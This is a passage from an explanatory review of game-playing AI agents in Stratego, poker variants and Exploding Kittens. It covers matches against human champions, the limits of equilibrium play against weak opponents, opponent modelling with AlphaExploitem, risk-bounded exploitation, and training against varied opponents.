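| Version of Ataraxos | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Without search | Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | 36 | 12 | 2 |
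| Without search | Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer's second series is the most useful test of whether experience helps. Both versions of the program chose their starting arrangements in the same way and had similar styles, so he began with 50 games of relevant practice. He did worse than in his first series, and a player equal to the program would lose by at least that much only about one time in 100. His practice clearly wasn't enough for him to match the program, but the results don't show that it was useless, because the change between series could be luck and adding search made the program stronger.

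The champions also faced a player unlike their usual opponents. Players noticed that Ataraxos often put its flag in a back corner, which people find hard to defend, and made some bluffs they considered far too risky. It also moved its pieces in ways that made them hard to identify. A person may need many games to get used to this style. Because Ataraxos chose each starting arrangement at random, a trick that depended on one arrangement might not work in the next game.

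These are board games, but the results matter for card games because the dou dizhu agent uses the same general design. They show that self-play can produce a fixed strategy that the best players fail to exploit over dozens of games, though a trained counter-strategy might still find weaknesses. Dou dizhu also has three players, while both forms of Stratego have two, so even a very good dou dizhu strategy has no general guarantee against losing.

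Weaknesses in an agent's strategy may be harder for people to find in card games because the deal adds luck. Suppose a poker player discovers an unusual bluff that gains 20 chips on average, with results that typically vary by 150 chips. They would need to try it about 220 times before the gain clearly stood out from luck. If they could use it once every 50 hands, this would take almost 11,000 hands. A regular online player could still play that many, and several players could share what they had learned.

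### Why equilibrium play can win too little

An agent with no exploitable weaknesses can still do worse than an expert against weak players. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last betting round and the opponent bets another 100. The agent's hand beats a bluff but loses to any strong hand. A bluff risks 100 chips to win 100, so an equilibrium player calls half the time with such hands, which makes bluffing break even.

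If the opponent never bluffs, every call loses 100 chips, so an equilibrium player who calls half the time loses an average of 50 chips per bet compared with always folding. An expert who knows the opponent well would fold every time. Against the equilibrium player, the opponent loses nothing by never bluffing, because a bluff would have broken even anyway.

The equilibrium player also wins less than it could when the opponent bluffs too much. If half the bets are bluffs, a call wins 200 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average gain of 50. A player who always calls gains an average of 50 chips per bet, while the equilibrium player calls only half the time and gains 25.

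Timbers and colleagues measured the total effect in Leduc poker by playing a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy from CFR+ against a poorly trained agent. The equilibrium strategy won, but only 30% as much as the best counter-strategy would have. In Liar's Dice, another bluffing game, the figure was 87%, so the shortfall depends on the game and the opponent.

Some equilibrium strategies do better than others against a particular weak player, but even the best of them can win much less than the maximum possible. Milec and colleagues calculated which equilibrium strategy would win the most from a random player in Leduc poker, and it won only 33% of the maximum.

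### Learning from earlier hands

Opponent modelling is meant to close this gap by predicting a player's next choices from their past ones. In the example above, an opponent who bluffs at the correct rate bluffs with a third of their bets. If the agent calls such an opponent ten times, the probability of seeing a strong hand every time is only (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. An agent that sees ten strong hands in a row can therefore start folding more often. But it sees the opponent's cards only when it calls, so against someone who never bluffs, it loses 1,000 chips over these ten calls.

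Murgoci and colleagues built an agent called AlphaExploitem that learns to use such evidence. It extends AlphaHoldem's design with a neural network that processes the actions and revealed cards from all earlier hands against the same opponent. During training, the agent played against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of older versions, and scripted players with typical human faults, such as almost always raising or almost always folding.

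In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won an average of 1.10 big blinds per hand from the scripted players it had trained against and 1.16 from 12 new ones. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same agent, it won only 0.54 from the familiar players and 0.52 from the new ones. An agent trained in the style of AlphaHoldem also won about 0.5 from the familiar players. AlphaExploitem gained the most from very aggressive players. Cautious players lost little to any of the agents.

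The gains were smaller in Kuhn poker, a three-card game where a single hand reveals very little about an opponent. Against familiar players, AlphaExploitem won 0.38 big blinds per hand with the earlier hands and 0.09 without them. Against new players, it won 0.10 with them and 0.03 without.

Leduc and Kuhn poker are much smaller than hold'em. Nearly all the scripted players kept the same habits throughout, whereas people vary their play and notice when an opponent starts to adjust. Murgoci and colleagues report no games against people, and they expect a good range of scripted opponents to be harder to write for full hold'em.

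### The risk of adapting

When an agent changes its strategy to exploit an opponent's mistake, it can create a weakness in its own play. If it always folds in the example above, the opponent can bluff every time and win the 100 chips already in the pot. An opponent might deliberately mislead the agent by showing only strong hands for a while and then starting to bluff.

Adjusting less reduces both the gain and the risk. If the agent calls 40% of the time instead of 50%, it saves 10 chips per bet against someone who never bluffs. But an opponent who does bluff now wins 100 chips 60% of the time and loses 100 the other 40%, for an average gain of 20 per bluff.

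AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy in both small games, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it kept its basic strength. But that test could easily miss a new weakness, because an equilibrium opponent bluffs just often enough to make calling and folding equally good with a medium hand. Even an agent that always folds such hands would lose nothing against it. Training a counter-strategy against AlphaExploitem would be a better test.

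Milec and colleagues offer a way to control the risk. Their method assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the best possible counter-strategy. It then looks for the strategy that does best against this mixture. With p = 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1, it exploits the model as much as possible. Apart from errors in the calculation, the method guarantees that

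exploitability ≤ gain against the model × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.5, a perfect opponent can win at most as much from the agent as the agent gains when the model is right. With p = 0.8, the limit is four times the gain. Exploitability was usually much lower than these limits. In Leduc poker with p = 0.5, it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. Some of the resulting strategies won more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost impossible to exploit.

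Exceptions occurred when the opponent was already close to perfect, because there was little to gain and small errors in estimating the value of later positions could make exploitability larger than the gain. The experiments gave the method an exact model of each opponent. In a real match, the agent would have to build that model from a limited number of hands, and it might be wrong.

### Training against outsiders

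Training can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar styles. *Alpha-Kitten*, the November 2026 study of Exploding Kittens, tests how much this helps. In the two-player version, one Exploding Kitten is hidden in the deck, and a player who draws it without a "Defuse" card loses. The study compares five training recipes over 1.33 million games.

In four of the recipes, agents first copied other trained agents. All the agents then played 1.25 million games against a mixture of fixed opponents and older versions of themselves. As training went on, older versions made up a growing share of the mixture. One recipe limited this by choosing fixed opponents at least 40% of the time. The table compares this recipe with an otherwise identical one and with the one that did best against other trained agents. The last column shows the average place in a final contest between the 20 strongest agents.

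| Recipe | Wins against two language models | Wins against random play | Wins against hand-written rules | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% fixed opponents | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Same, without the minimum | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Best against trained agents | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

Agents that practiced more against fixed opponents had the best results against all four outsiders but some of the worst against other trained agents. A plausible explanation is that agents that mostly play their older versions learn to beat strong players with a similar style, while playing fixed opponents exposes agents to a wider range of play. The study didn't test this directly.

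The differences in win rate against the language models are too large to be due to luck in the games, but luck in training could explain part of them, because each result comes from a single training run. The random player and the hand-written program were among the fixed opponents in training, so only the language models were unfamiliar. Neither language model was strong, as one won 50% of its games against random play and the other 66%. The results therefore provide little evidence about how to prepare an agent for a strong person with an unusual style.

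How well a trained agent did also depended on which other agent it played. In 15% of the possible groups of three among the top 20, the agents beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. One agent won the second-most games in the final contest despite losing to 11 of its 19 opponents, because it beat some opponents heavily and lost narrowly to others.

Still, an agent can do well against both other agents and language models. The winner of the final contest beat all 19 other agents and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, compared with 92.8% for the best agents on that test. With 400 games each, a difference that small could easily be luck.
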